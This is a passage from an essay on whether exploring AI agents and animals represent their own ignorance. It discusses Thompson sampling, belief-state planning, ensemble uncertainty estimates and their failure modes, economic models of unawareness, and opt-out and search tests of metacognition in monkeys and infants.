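Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, involves no such number. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. The agent draws one possible win rate at random from each lever's posterior, then pulls the lever with the higher draw as though the draws were correct. Draws for the old lever are nearly always between 0.45 and 0.65, while draws for the new one can fall almost anywhere from 0 to 1. The new lever has the higher draw about 43% of the time. If the new lever had won 49 of 98 pulls, its estimate would still be 0.5, but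 it would have the higher draw only about 24% of the time.

Thompson sampling can therefore direct exploration well. In one of Russo and colleagues' examples, one lever has won 600 of 1,000 pulls, another 400 of 1,000, and a third two of five. The agent picks the third lever 18% of the time and the second almost never, although their estimated win rates are nearly the same. It does this without computing variance, entropy or disagreement.

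Neural networks can use the same method. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) includes a comparison in which several networks train on resampled data, and one of them, drawn at random, controls the agent for a whole episode. Suppose five networks all predict 0.55 for the old lever but predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the new one. The agent will pull the new lever in two episodes out of five on average, although no part of it compares the networks' predictions. It meets the causal standard, because more data would change what it does, but fails the signal standard, because no separate state represents its ignorance. Well-directed exploration is therefore poor evidence that an agent represents what it doesn't know.

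An agent can also plan over belief states, as in what researchers call a Bayes-adaptive decision process. Its state includes its current posterior as well as its situation, so each imagined pull changes both its winnings and its beliefs. Suppose the agent has ten pulls and must choose one lever for the last nine after seeing the result of the first. If it tries the new lever and wins, its posterior will be Beta(3, 2) and its estimate 0.6, so it will stay. If it loses, its estimate will be 0.4 and it will go back to the old lever. The expected number of wins is:

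0.5 + 9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 5.675

Starting with the old lever gives 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 expected wins, because one more result there could not change which lever looks better. The agent therefore tries the new lever. With only two pulls, it would stay with the old lever, because trying the new one first would give 1.075 expected wins, compared with 1.1 for the old one.

| Rule | Old lever | New lever | Choice |
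|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.55 | 0.50 | old |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.60 | 0.72 | new |
| Thompson sampling | ahead in 57% of draws | ahead in 43% of draws | varies |
| Belief-state planning, ten pulls | 5.5 wins | 5.675 wins | new |
| Belief-state planning, two pulls | 1.1 wins | 1.075 wins | old |

This planner adds no bonus for information. It values a test only because the result might improve a later choice.

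*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) combines this kind of planning with a value for information itself. It uses active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as forms of Bayesian inference. In its example, one of two outer levers increases the player's winnings and the other reduces them, but the player doesn't know which is which and can't switch after choosing. A central lever adds no winnings but reveals the answer. A simpler agent pulls the central lever because doing so resolves uncertainty. A "sophisticated" agent also considers, in the paper's words, "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that". It works out what it would believe after each possible answer, and that its next choice would then be safe.

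### Whether a predicted belief is a metarepresentation

Friston and colleagues call these states beliefs about beliefs. If a planner predicts that its estimate will be 0.6 after a win, the prediction seems to be correct only if the estimate becomes 0.6. That condition concerns the content of another representation, as Shea's test requires.

The deflationary reply is that a belief state is just one more variable. Suppose a player draws from an urn that starts with two winning balls and two losing ones, and after each draw puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. The chances of winning on each draw are exactly what the agent predicts for the new lever. The same program could plan for the urn, and "three winning, two losing" would then describe the urn's contents.

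Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, support this reply mathematically. For problems in which an agent makes some observations and then commits to an answer, they proved that sophisticated planning produces the same policy as an ordinary planning method that takes the agent's probabilities as its state and adds expected information gain to the reward. The agent may not need the tree of imagined beliefs either. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) argues that, in one test maze, the advantage of sophisticated inference depends on combining a drive for information with actions that vary with future states, and that the agent can get both without a tree search.

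These results show that the calculation needs no special mechanism for reasoning about beliefs, but they don't establish what the variable represents in a particular agent, since the same equation can describe an urn or a memory.

A fault can separate the two. Suppose the lever agent's memory fails to record wins on the new lever. The agent tries that lever, expecting to stay if it wins, but its estimate remains at 0.5 even after a win, so it always goes back to the old lever. It averages 0.5 + 9 × 0.55 = 5.45 wins, fewer than the 5.5 it would have averaged by never testing. Although the agent was right about the lever's chances, it wrongly predicted its own later estimate. That false prediction explains at least part of the loss, because a planner that allowed for the fault would have chosen the old lever, though a critic could still blame the faulty memory alone.

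Of the five designs, belief-state planning therefore has the best claim to contain a metarepresentation, though only in the weaker sense, which doesn't require the agent to represent its belief *as* a belief. Even so, representing *my estimate will be 0.6 after a win* is different from representing *I do not know this lever's chances*. An observer can infer that the planner's present knowledge is incomplete because the planner expects its estimate to change, but the planner can choose well without representing that fact.

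### Removing the ensemble after training

Researchers can test whether a finished agent depends on its ensemble by stopping the training, removing the ensemble and checking whether the agent's choices change. If they don't, the agent wasn't using the ensemble.

If removing the ensemble changes the agent's behavior, the loss of the uncertainty number may not be the cause. In MAX, the ensemble also predicts where each movement leads, so the planner could not plan without it. With Thompson sampling, removing all but one of the networks would end the variation between episodes, even though the agent never computed an uncertainty number. A better test keeps the networks and their predictions but replaces the uncertainty number with a constant.

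| Design | What the finished agent does when the number is constant |
|---|---|
| Policy trained by random network distillation | the same as before |
| Planner that searches at each choice | no longer favours places where the networks disagree |
| Upper confidence bound | takes the old lever |
| Thompson sampling | the same as before, because there is no number to replace |
| Belief-state planning | the same as before, unless the experimenter also stops its imagined beliefs from changing, in which case it takes the old lever |

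An experimenter can also raise the number for a familiar lever and see whether the agent goes to it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a similar experiment on Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers had trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out the board position from the network's internal activity. When researchers altered the activity that the probe had identified, the network's output changed. This is evidence that the network was using that activity. The probe's success alone didn't show this, because the probe might have relied on information that the network didn't use.

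A negative result applies only to the number that the experimenter changed. A policy with a memory might have learned its own way to track which rooms it has seen, which would still work if the ensemble were removed.

### Whether only the designer reads it as self-knowledge

A sceptic can say that the agent merely computes a variance, which only its designer takes as a sign of ignorance. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post about interpreting language models, similarly requires that a state that really represents something be able to misrepresent "by its own lights", without an outside interpreter to judge whether it is accurate.

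The sceptic is right about a finished policy trained by random network distillation. Even if an engineer kept the two networks running and displayed the error between their outputs on a screen, only the engineer would use it.

The case is less clear while the agent is still learning, because the training algorithm uses the bonus to change the policy. Shea's dopamine signal also works by changing expectations, and nobody attributes it to an outside observer, because the learning happens inside the monkey. If the training algorithm counts as part of the agent, something in the agent uses the bonus, but only until a company ships the policy without that algorithm.

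The sceptic has a weaker case against a planner that searches at each choice, because replacing the number would change the planner's choices even if no engineer ever looked at it. The sceptic could reply that the number's function still comes from the designer. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) describes a view, which it associates with the philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, that the functions behind mental representation are part of the natural world and not relative to some person. A variance formula that an engineer wrote for a purpose may not have that kind of function. The agent in *Never Give Up* is a better candidate for having one, because its designers supplied the bonus as an input but training determined how the network would respond to it.

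The objection may also assume that a number means something only if someone understands it. Applied to minds, that assumption requires someone or something to do the monitoring, and nobody can specify who or what that is. Moulin and Souchay (2015) call this the homunculus problem in *An active inference and epistemic value view of metacognition*. They think active inference helps because it can explain how people search their memory for a word they feel they know in terms of curiosity and the usefulness of what they retrieve. The alarm-call theory doesn't need an inner reader either. It needs only a consumer that responds suitably, and a planner can be one.

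The same theory limits what the number can mean to the planner. When disagreement about a place is high, the planner sends the agent there. That response is appropriate when a visit would teach the agent a lot, so the theory supports reading high disagreement as *much to learn here*. The number would be about the prediction only for a part of the agent that used it to decide how much to bet on that prediction. The sceptic is therefore wrong that the number has meaning only for the designer, but a designer who says that a route planner knows what it doesn't know is claiming more than the planner's use of the number supports.

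## Checking whether the number tracks what the agent does not know

A planner can depend on a number that is a poor guide to the agent's ignorance, so we have to compare the two. This is easiest when some setting of the model would predict correctly and the agent only lacks the data to find it.

### Two requirements

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent collects data and be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) lists both among the properties that any such estimate should have.

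The estimate can rise after a single result, but it should not rise on average. An agent that has won nine pulls out of nine has the posterior Beta(10, 1), with a variance of 0.007. If it loses the tenth pull, the variance correctly rises to 0.011, because the loss casts doubt on what looked like a sure thing. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) proves that with an exact posterior, the information gain never rises when averaged over the results the agent might see next. It can stay flat, as it does for Young's agent that only ever pulls the wrong lever. So if an ensemble's estimate keeps rising as data come in, the cause is probably that the ensemble approximates the posterior poorly, not that the formula is wrong.

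*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that ensembles still set the standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested networks that replace slow engineering simulations, such as those of airflow around a car. On one dataset, they compared an ensemble with two other methods, and all three generally gave higher uncertainty where errors were larger. They also trained a model with one of the other methods on fastback cars and then tested it on estate cars. Its uncertainty was concentrated around the rear of the body, where the shape was new.

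### Larger networks that disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten networks to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles, and varied the number of training images. With a thousand images or more, uncertainty fell as the training set grew and was clearly higher for the photographs the ensemble got wrong. With fewer than a thousand, uncertainty rose as the training set grew and hardly differed between mistakes and correct answers.

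Fellaji and Pennerath then also varied the size of the networks, using a simpler design. On handwritten digits, larger networks disagreed less. On the photographs, the estimate was low in the largest networks with the least data, where they had expected a peak. The "hole" in their title refers to this low estimate.

The same networks were bad at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Fellaji and Pennerath tested the photograph networks on pictures of house numbers and measured how well uncertainty separated these from ordinary photographs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell below 0.5 for large networks with few training images and for small networks with many, which means their uncertainty tended to be higher on ordinary photographs than on house numbers. An agent that explored by seeking out inputs where one of these ensembles gave high uncertainty would tend to prefer what it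 had already seen.

The researchers also expected uncertainty to grow with the size of the network, since a model with more adjustable parts can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and colleagues show that this holds for a simple linear model with uncorrelated features:

average epistemic variance = number of features / (1/prior variance + number of examples/noise variance)

If both variances on the right are 1, a model with 10 features and 99 examples has an epistemic variance of 0.1, and a model with 20 features has 0.2. It is less clear that neural networks should follow this pattern, because extra weights may add few new ways of fitting the data, and the larger networks in these experiments were somewhat more accurate. If the estimate fails to respond properly to data or to unfamiliar images, that is better evidence that it is bad than if it fails to grow with the size of the network.

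### Disagreement that averaging hides

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible explanation for the effect of size. Suppose that independently trained networks make predictions about a lever with a variance of 0.08, as in the earlier example of a divided ensemble. If each network is replaced by the average of ten such networks, the variance between these averages is only about 0.008. With averages of a hundred networks, it falls to about 0.0008, even though nobody has pulled the lever again.

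Kirsch divided 24 trained image networks into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and compared the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew, the disagreement between these averages shrank and became a slightly worse guide to which pictures were unfamiliar. The total disagreement among the 24 networks stayed the same, but more of it was within the groups, so comparing their averages missed it.

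Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network works like an ensemble, because it averages over many internal parts that would disagree if each answered alone. In ensembles trained on digits, disagreement did fall as the networks got wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing, but it became slightly better at distinguishing the two. Uncertainty estimates can therefore become much smaller and still rank inputs well. A planner that looks for the highest estimate might explore just as well with wider networks, but an agent that stops for help above a fixed threshold would stop less often as its networks got wider.

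### Members that agree and are wrong

Graph neural networks work on connected points, such as road junctions or the atoms in a molecule, and use information from neighbouring points in each prediction. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of these networks on eight datasets. An ensemble of five predicted traffic speeds on a road network with a typical error of 13.6, compared with 16.4 for a baseline that gave every road the same average speed and the same spread. But the ensemble did worse than the baseline, 2.39 to 1.37, on a score that also penalises misplaced confidence, where lower is better. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, and some of its peaks were at places where it had training data.

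On the other datasets the ensembles beat the baseline, but they were hardly better than one network. In classification they gave the right answers less than 1% more probability than a single network did, whereas the gain in well-known image experiments was roughly 20%. When the test data differed from the training data, as it did in two datasets, errors grew, but the networks' predictions still agreed and the ensemble's advantage stayed below 3%.

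Vieira and colleagues attribute this agreement partly to the mixing. Networks that fit the training data must agree at the training points. If their predictions also change little around each of those points, they cannot differ much between them. The researchers proved a limit of this kind on disagreement about individual points. They also averaged the networks' weights into a single network to check whether the networks had learned the same weights. The averaged network generally performed worse than the originals, so the networks had apparently found different weights that produce nearly the same predictions.

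Successful training can even cause ensemble members to agree. In a version of Young's lever problem, the right lever pays either nine times in ten or one time in ten, depending on a hidden fact that the left lever gives no information about. Young trained ensembles of eight networks on simulated cases. Without the hidden fact, the best single prediction is 0.5, so every well-trained network ends up predicting 0.5. An ensemble that represented the possibilities properly would have about half its members predicting 0.9 and half predicting 0.1. The correct information gain for the right lever is 0.53 bits, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end.

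Checking calibration, the usual test of quality, would miss this. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 50% chance happen half the time, and across all the simulated cases the right lever pays half the time. An ensemble's predictions can therefore be perfectly calibrated while its measure of ignorance is close to zero for something it has never observed.

Young also shows how an ensemble can overestimate uncertainty. In linear models with more weights than data, doubling the spread of the random starting weights makes the ensemble's variance four times as large, even though the data are the same. The variance is right only if the designer happens to choose a starting spread that matches a sensible prior.

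### How well the repairs work

Fellaji and colleagues propose a fix that biases the networks slightly in different directions. For images in ten categories, they train ten networks and bias each towards a different category. This has the same effect on training as adding one fake example of that category for every 20 real examples. Where the real data don't settle the answer, these biases make the networks disagree.

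The table compares ordinary ensembles with repaired ones. The percentages show how often the estimate moved in the expected direction when the researchers enlarged the training set or the network. The scores below them show how well the estimate picked out unfamiliar images and the ensemble's own mistakes. A score of 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing.

| | Ensemble | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
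|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with more data | ordinary | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| | repaired | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Rises with a larger network | ordinary | 0% | 17% | 15% |
| | repaired | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Picks out unfamiliar images | ordinary | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| | repaired | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Picks out own mistakes | ordinary | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| | repaired | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

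The repair nearly always makes the estimate move in the right direction. It does much less to make the estimate useful, and estimates from the repaired ensembles were slightly worse at identifying the ensembles' mistakes on all three datasets. I would expect this from a method that makes networks disagree on purpose, because it can guarantee that they differ when data are scarce, but not that they differ most where they are most likely to be wrong.

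Kirsch tried to recover the hidden disagreement instead. From a single wide network trained on digits, he extracted ten smaller ones that still classified well but used parts of the network that differed as much as possible. They disagreed almost as much as an ordinary ensemble of wide networks, but they were worse at spotting pictures of clothing than the plain output of the original network. He calls the results "mixed but promising" on large ready-made image networks, where he extracted the ensembles more simply.

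An agent can also estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. On the road network, an approximate Bayesian version of the graph network scored 1.32, just better than the baseline. A Gaussian process, which makes predictions from an explicit measure of how closely points are related, scored 0.98, and its uncertainty grew with distance from the training data. This method suits traffic because speeds on connected roads tend to be similar. Tangsali and colleagues warn that it can fail when a network first turns each car into a list of features, because if an unfamiliar car gets familiar features, the Gaussian process's uncertainty will not grow.

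### A coin that alternates

These failures do not rule out fixing the number with a better approximation, but a coin example shows why even an exact posterior is not enough.

Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. A Bayesian learner assumes that the flips are independent, so it tries to learn only the coin's long-run chance of heads. After 500 heads and 500 tails, its posterior is Beta(501, 501), with a variance of about 0.00025, and the expected information gain from another flip is about 0.0007 bits. By these measures the learner has almost nothing left to learn, even though it has missed the alternation, which would let it predict each flip from the one before.

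The learner still gives heads a probability of 0.5, so it is as uncertain as possible about the next flip. It attributes nearly all of this uncertainty to chance, although none of it is due to chance. More data make this error worse. After a million flips, the variance is a thousand times smaller, but the predictions are no better. The learner would also pass a calibration test, because it gives heads a 50% chance and heads come up half the time.

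An ensemble would not help. If none of the networks receives the previous flip as an input, their predictions will all settle near 0.5, and the bonus for the coin will fade just as it does for television static. A bonus for raw prediction error would keep the agent watching the coin, but also the static.

The learner's model is misspecified, meaning that none of its settings describes the true process. Its posterior still narrows around the setting that fits best, so a narrow posterior is not evidence of a good fit. Jain and Bates assume in their proofs that the model is not misspecified, but they concede that this assumption looks unrealistic for deep neural networks.

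The learner's ignorance of the rule is hard to classify. More flips will never remove it, so it is not epistemic on the usual definition, and it certainly is not chance. Kirsch's definition allows epistemic uncertainty to be reduced by "more expressive models" as well as by more data, which would make ignorance of the rule epistemic, but the learner's own number still doesn't include it. Tangsali and colleagues have a similar problem with their simulations, which contain no randomness. They call a network's remaining errors model discrepancy, and in the one method that estimates these errors, they keep them separate from epistemic uncertainty.

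### Possibilities the agent does not have in mind

Someone who plans a garden as though the earth were flat is knowingly using a misspecified model. The coin learner's ignorance is deeper, because nothing in its model represents alternation. Economists call this unawareness.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who is having a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that the regulations will stop him, and it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know it.

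Economists usually describe knowledge with a state space, a list of all the ways the world might be. A person knows something if it is true in every state that the person considers possible. In the most common version, people automatically know what they do not know, so the phrase applies to everyone. This version also rules out the man with the driveway. Dekel and colleagues proved that dropping the assumption that people know their own ignorance is not enough to fix this.

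They require that someone who is unaware of a thing doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they don't know it. Nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular thing, because knowing this would bring the thing to mind. And someone who is unaware of a thing is unaware of being unaware of it. Now suppose the man is unaware of the regulation:

1. He is also unaware of his own unawareness.
2. He therefore does not know that he doesn't know he is unaware.
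3. But nobody can ever know that they are unaware of a particular thing, so "he doesn't know he is unaware of the regulation" is true in every state.
4. In a standard model, people know whatever is true in every state. The man therefore does know that he doesn't know he is unaware, which contradicts step 2.

So in a standard model that meets these conditions, nobody is unaware of anything. Dekel and colleagues say this is because people in such a model must understand the list of states better than an unaware person could.

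Later papers disagree about how far the result of Dekel and colleagues extends. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) argue that it does not establish the claim in the original paper's title, that standard state-space models preclude unawareness. They distinguish three notions of awareness and think that standard models can handle two of them. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) proposes a different definition of knowledge that leaves room for unawareness in the standard model. By contrast, *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) points out that the theorems are much more general than the state-space models in which Dekel and colleagues stated them.

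The theorem is about economists' models of people, so it does not apply directly to a learning program. But the coin learner has a similar problem. Its probabilities for the coin's possible biases add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a coin without a fixed bias.

Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, proves a related limit on knowledge in general, that nobody can know of their own second-order ignorance. Someone is ignorant of whether it is raining in London if they know neither that it is nor that it isn't. They are second-order ignorant if they also don't know whether they are ignorant of this. The proof assumes that whatever people know is true, and that when they know something, they know that they know it.

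A second-order ignorant traveller cannot know whether it is raining, because she would then know that she knew, and would no longer be second-order ignorant. So she is ignorant about the rain and doesn't know that she is. She also cannot know that this description fits her, because she would then know that she was ignorant about the rain.

A person can find out later that she was ignorant of something without realizing it, but she cannot know this while it is still the case. This suggests that no signal could give an agent a complete record of where it is ignorant without registering it, because an accurate entry would register the ignorance.

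The result depends on the assumption that people who know something also know that they know it, which many philosophers reject. Fine shows that without this assumption, people can know of their own second-order ignorance. If people also know what they do not know, second-order ignorance cannot occur. In a talk described in St Petersburg University's *Don't We Know What We Don't Know?*, Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen argues that people can justifiably assert that they are ignorant of their ignorance even though they cannot know it.

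### Leaving room for what the model lacks

One reply is to give the learner more hypotheses, such as one in which the chance of heads can depend on the previous flip. After ten alternating flips, the data are 46 times as probable under this hypothesis as under independence. After 1,000 flips, the learner gives tails a probability of about 0.998 whenever the last flip was heads.

But this learner would miss a coin that repeats two heads and two tails, because half of its heads follow heads. To catch that pattern, it has to remember two flips, and other patterns need longer memories. A designer can include every length of memory, giving longer ones less initial probability. The designer could even include every computer program that outputs heads and tails, but then no computer could carry out the calculation exactly.

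A learner with an open list of rules still works from a fixed set of inputs. If a lamp in the next room controlled the coin, a learner that received only the flips might never find the rule. In *Epistemic Memory*, Ho, Peng and colleagues (2025) criticise uncertainty estimates for measuring only how reliable predictions are within an assumed way of representing the world. Their example is a robot that has learned to sort objects by colour and then has to work where only depth or heat readings are reliable.

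A designer could instead reserve some probability for "something else", which is appealing because people seem to have a similar kind of modesty. Dekel and colleagues accept that someone may know there is something they are unaware of, as long as they do not know what it is. Fine's theorem is stricter and rules out knowing that one is second-order ignorant about at least one item on a given list. But a "something else" hypothesis covers possibilities that are not on any list, and the agent only has to give it some probability, not know that it is true.

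The probability of "something else" is hard to update because Bayes' rule works from each hypothesis's predictions, and "something else" makes none. Suppose the designer has it treat every sequence of flips as equally likely and gives it a starting probability of 1%. After 1,000 alternating flips, its probability has risen to about 20%. Any 1,000 flips with 500 heads would produce the same rise, whatever their order, including flips of an ordinary fair coin. The rise therefore doesn't show that the agent has begun to suspect its model is wrong. If the designer instead fixes the probability at 1%, the agent will have the same doubt about everything, which will not help it decide where to look.

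Checking the model against the data works better for a coin that alternates between heads and tails. In 1,000 independent flips, a fair coin would switch sides about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. The alternating coin switches 999 times, more than 30 standard deviations above that. An agent that ran this check would have strong evidence that its model was wrong, however narrow its posterior had become.

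However, a check can reveal an error only if it tests something the model gets wrong. Counting heads would reveal nothing, since the coin produces exactly the number the model predicts. Counting switches would miss a coin that repeats two heads and two tails, because it switches 499 times in 1,000 flips, about as often as the model predicts. A check can also show that a model is wrong without showing what would be right. Still, if the agent uses the result, a failed check is a much better candidate for a state that represents a gap in the agent's own model than a narrow posterior is.

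### What the failures imply about content

An uncertainty estimate that fails to track the agent's ignorance may still represent it, because misrepresenting something requires content about it. A fuel gauge stuck at "full", for example, can be wrong about the tank only because its reading is about the tank. Likewise, if a collapsed ensemble misrepresents the agent's ignorance, its low number is about that ignorance. A sceptic who denies this has to say instead that the number misleads only the engineers who rely on it.

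The kind of failure matters, however, for what content we should assign to the number. When an ensemble's members become near copies, the number is low although the data have not settled the question the model poses, so *settled* is false. The coin learner's data have settled the long-run chance of heads, which is 0.5, so its low variance is accurate if it means *settled* and inaccurate if it means *known*. Nagel's mistaken cat raised the same ambiguity, but in that case the signal could be expected to bring knowledge most of the time. The coin learner's variance can never respond to a missing rule, so its usefulness never depends on tracking one, which is a good reason to prefer the narrower content, *settled*.

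An agent with a working estimate may therefore represent which of the questions built into its model it does not yet have the data to answer. This is a real form of sensitivity to ignorance, but it supports only a narrow claim to awareness, because most of what an agent does not know lies outside those questions. Suppose the ant's maze had a door that opened on every second visit, and the ant's models had no record of past visits. The models would come to agree that the door opens half the time, so MAX would stop planning routes to it.

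## Testing for awareness by behaviour

An engineer can read an ensemble's variance directly from a program, but researchers have to infer from behaviour whether an animal or infant is aware of its own ignorance. In the most common test, the subject can decline a hard trial. In another, it can look for missing information before it chooses. An engineer could give either test to an ensemble agent, but a very simple agent passes both, so passing would be weak evidence of awareness without further controls.

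### Declining a hard trial

The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues ran many of the early experiments. Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes one in which they trained two nine-year-old rhesus monkeys on a video game. The game showed a series of images and then a single image. To earn food, the monkey reported whether the single image had been in the series by choosing "there", "not there" or "don't know".

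A common version tests perception instead of memory. As Comstock describes it, the subject learns to press one key when a screen has many lit pixels ("dense") and another when it has few ("sparse"). The experimenter then makes the screens harder to tell apart and adds a third key that skips the trial. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong answer brings a time-out, and skipping leads straight to the next trial. Carruthers and Williams report that most macaques skip more often as the task gets harder, and that people show a very similar pattern.

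Robert Hampton tested memory in rhesus macaques in 2001. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick the matching picture. On some trials it could decline the test and take a less preferred food instead. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole*, a study of an Arctic fox that reviews this work, the monkeys matched less accurately after longer waits and declined tests after long waits. When they could decline, their accuracy stayed high even after long waits, which suggests that they declined the tests they would have failed. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* adds that in later experiments, monkeys also tended to decline when the experimenter had shown them no picture to remember.

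Capuchin monkeys at first did not use the skip key sensibly, and some researchers concluded that the monkeys lacked metacognition. In 2016, Michael Beran and colleagues had capuchins choose among six items instead of two, which cut the chance of a lucky guess from 50% to about 17%. The capuchins then began to skip hard trials.

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that animals typically need many hundreds of trials to learn to use the option strategically.

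### Looking before choosing

In the search test, an experimenter hides food in one of two places without letting the animal see which. The animal can check before it chooses. Carruthers and Williams report that macaques and apes look first when they don't know where the food is, while capuchins fail the test. Pigeons fail a similar test in which they have to seek out a picture they need for a matching task.

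A person in the same position would probably say they looked because they didn't know where the food was and wanted to know. Carruthers and Williams think this explanation is wrong even for people. On their account, a question about the world prompts the person to look, just as a question prompted the food-storing bird to forage.

### Infants who keep searching

Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, measured how long infants stick with a choice. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes while an 18-month-old watched, closed a curtain for 3 to 12 seconds, and then asked the infant to point to the toy. The infant could then search the chosen box, but the toy was in a pocket out of reach, so searching did not reveal whether the choice was right. The 29 infants pointed correctly more often than chance only after the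 3-second wait. After that wait, they also searched longer when they had chosen the right box.

In another experiment, 22 infants sometimes received a box they could not open. They could ask their caregiver to open it or reach for the other box. After a 3-second wait, they were more likely to ask for help if they had chosen correctly and more likely to switch if they had not.

Goupil and Kouider also tested 55 infants aged 12 months, who looked toward a face that flashed on one side of a screen. When the flash was long enough to see, the infants waited longer for the face to return if they had looked to the correct side. Their brains also produced a stronger electrical response after a wrong look than after a right one. Adults show a similar response to their errors after about 100 milliseconds, compared with about 400 in the infants.

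These experiments test persistence after a choice, which is different from declining a trial. Proust cites a closer parallel, in which 20-month-olds asked an adult for help when a choice was too difficult.

### A simple agent that passes

Suppose an agent earns +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.2 for declining. If *p* is its chance of being right, then:

expected value of answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

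Answering is worth less than 0.2 whenever *p* is below 0.6, so the agent should decline those trials. On an easy screen with *p* at 0.95, answering is worth 0.9, so the agent answers. On a hard screen with *p* at 0.55, answering is worth 0.1, so it declines. Like Hampton's monkeys, it will be more accurate on the tests it accepts than if it had to take them all.

For the search test, suppose food worth 1 is in one of two places and looking first reduces the payoff by 0.1. If the agent didn't see the food being hidden, guessing is worth 0.5 on average, while looking and then going to the right place is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it should look. If it did see, going straight to the food is worth 1, so it should not look.

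Neither rule refers to the agent's own mind. Instead of representing its chance of being right, the agent can represent that *pressing "dense" will probably bring food*, which is about a key and some food. The value of looking depends on what the agent will do afterwards. A belief-state planner would calculate that value by predicting its own later estimate, and this prediction is the best candidate for a metarepresentation among the designs compared earlier. But an agent could also learn from experience that looking first brings in 0.9 on average, and it would behave the same way in the test.

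Animals do not always follow the payoff rule for looking. Carruthers and Williams describe experiments in which pigeons and monkeys accepted a smaller reward to find out a few seconds early whether any reward was coming. The information could not change the outcome, so by the payoff rule they were wasting food. An agent with an exploration bonus would do the same, because it counts information as a reward in itself.

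A simple agent can also behave like the infants. Goupil and Kouider considered the objection that infants search longer when their memory of the toy's location is strong. They replied that the infants should then have searched less after longer waits, and the length of the wait had no significant overall effect. But memory also varies between trials with the same wait. Suppose an agent has a noisy memory signal that favours one box or the other, points to the box it favours, and searches for a time proportional to the signal's strength. If the agent is right 65% of the time, the average strength is 0.96 after correct choices and 0.67 after errors, in units of the noise. If a long wait leaves only noise, the average is 0.80 in both cases.

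This agent searches longer after correct choices only when its memory is better than chance, just as the infants did. Overall, it searches about 7% longer after the short wait than after the long one (0.86 compared with 0.80), a difference an experiment with 29 infants could easily miss. The infants' behaviour is therefore weak evidence that they evaluate their decisions in addition to remembering where the toy went. Goupil and Kouider may not object to this agent's simplicity, since they think metacognitive sensitivity comes from simple evaluations of the quality of internal representations.

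### Explanations from reward and risk

An agent can pass the opt-out test without estimating its chance of success. In 2012, the psychologist Mike Le Pelley argued that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error learning that exploring agents also use, can explain the monkeys' behaviour. In Proust's description of this account, an animal with noisy perception tends to produce whichever response it has associated with the greater reward.

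A learner could keep a running average of what each key has earned for each kind of screen. With the payoffs above, both answer keys average close to 0 near the boundary between sparse and dense, because the learner is right about half the time there. The skip key always earns 0.2, so after enough trials the learner skips screens in the middle of the range, although it has stored only averages. Animals need many hundreds of trials, as one would expect from this kind of learning.

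Comstock accepts such explanations for the early experiments, in which monkeys had weeks of training and were rewarded immediately. A monkey could also have learned to skip whenever it noticed that its arm was slow to move, in which case it was monitoring its body rather than its mind. Comstock rejects the explanation for later experiments, some of which did not let the animals learn which of their responses had been correct.

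Carruthers and Williams also think that trained associations are too simple an explanation. In their view, a monkey imagines the actions open to it, foresees how each is likely to turn out, and feels better or worse about each action accordingly. On a hard trial, both answers seem likely to end in a boring time-out, so skipping feels better. The monkey is judging a risk, which doesn't require it to think about its own uncertainty.

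The capuchin results support this explanation. In 2012, before Beran's team tried the version with six items, Carruthers and a colleague had suggested that capuchins might simply be less sensitive to risk than macaques. A difference in how much the two species dislike time-outs could be enough to explain their behaviour. Suppose a capuchin dislikes a time-out half as much as it likes the reward for a correct answer, and skipping is worth nothing. With two items, a pure guess is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the capuchin should never skip. With six items, a guess is worth about 0.17 − 0.42 = −0.25, so it should skip when it cannot tell which answer is right. A macaque that disliked time-outs three times as much as the capuchin would already skip in the two-item task whenever its chance of being right fell below 0.6.

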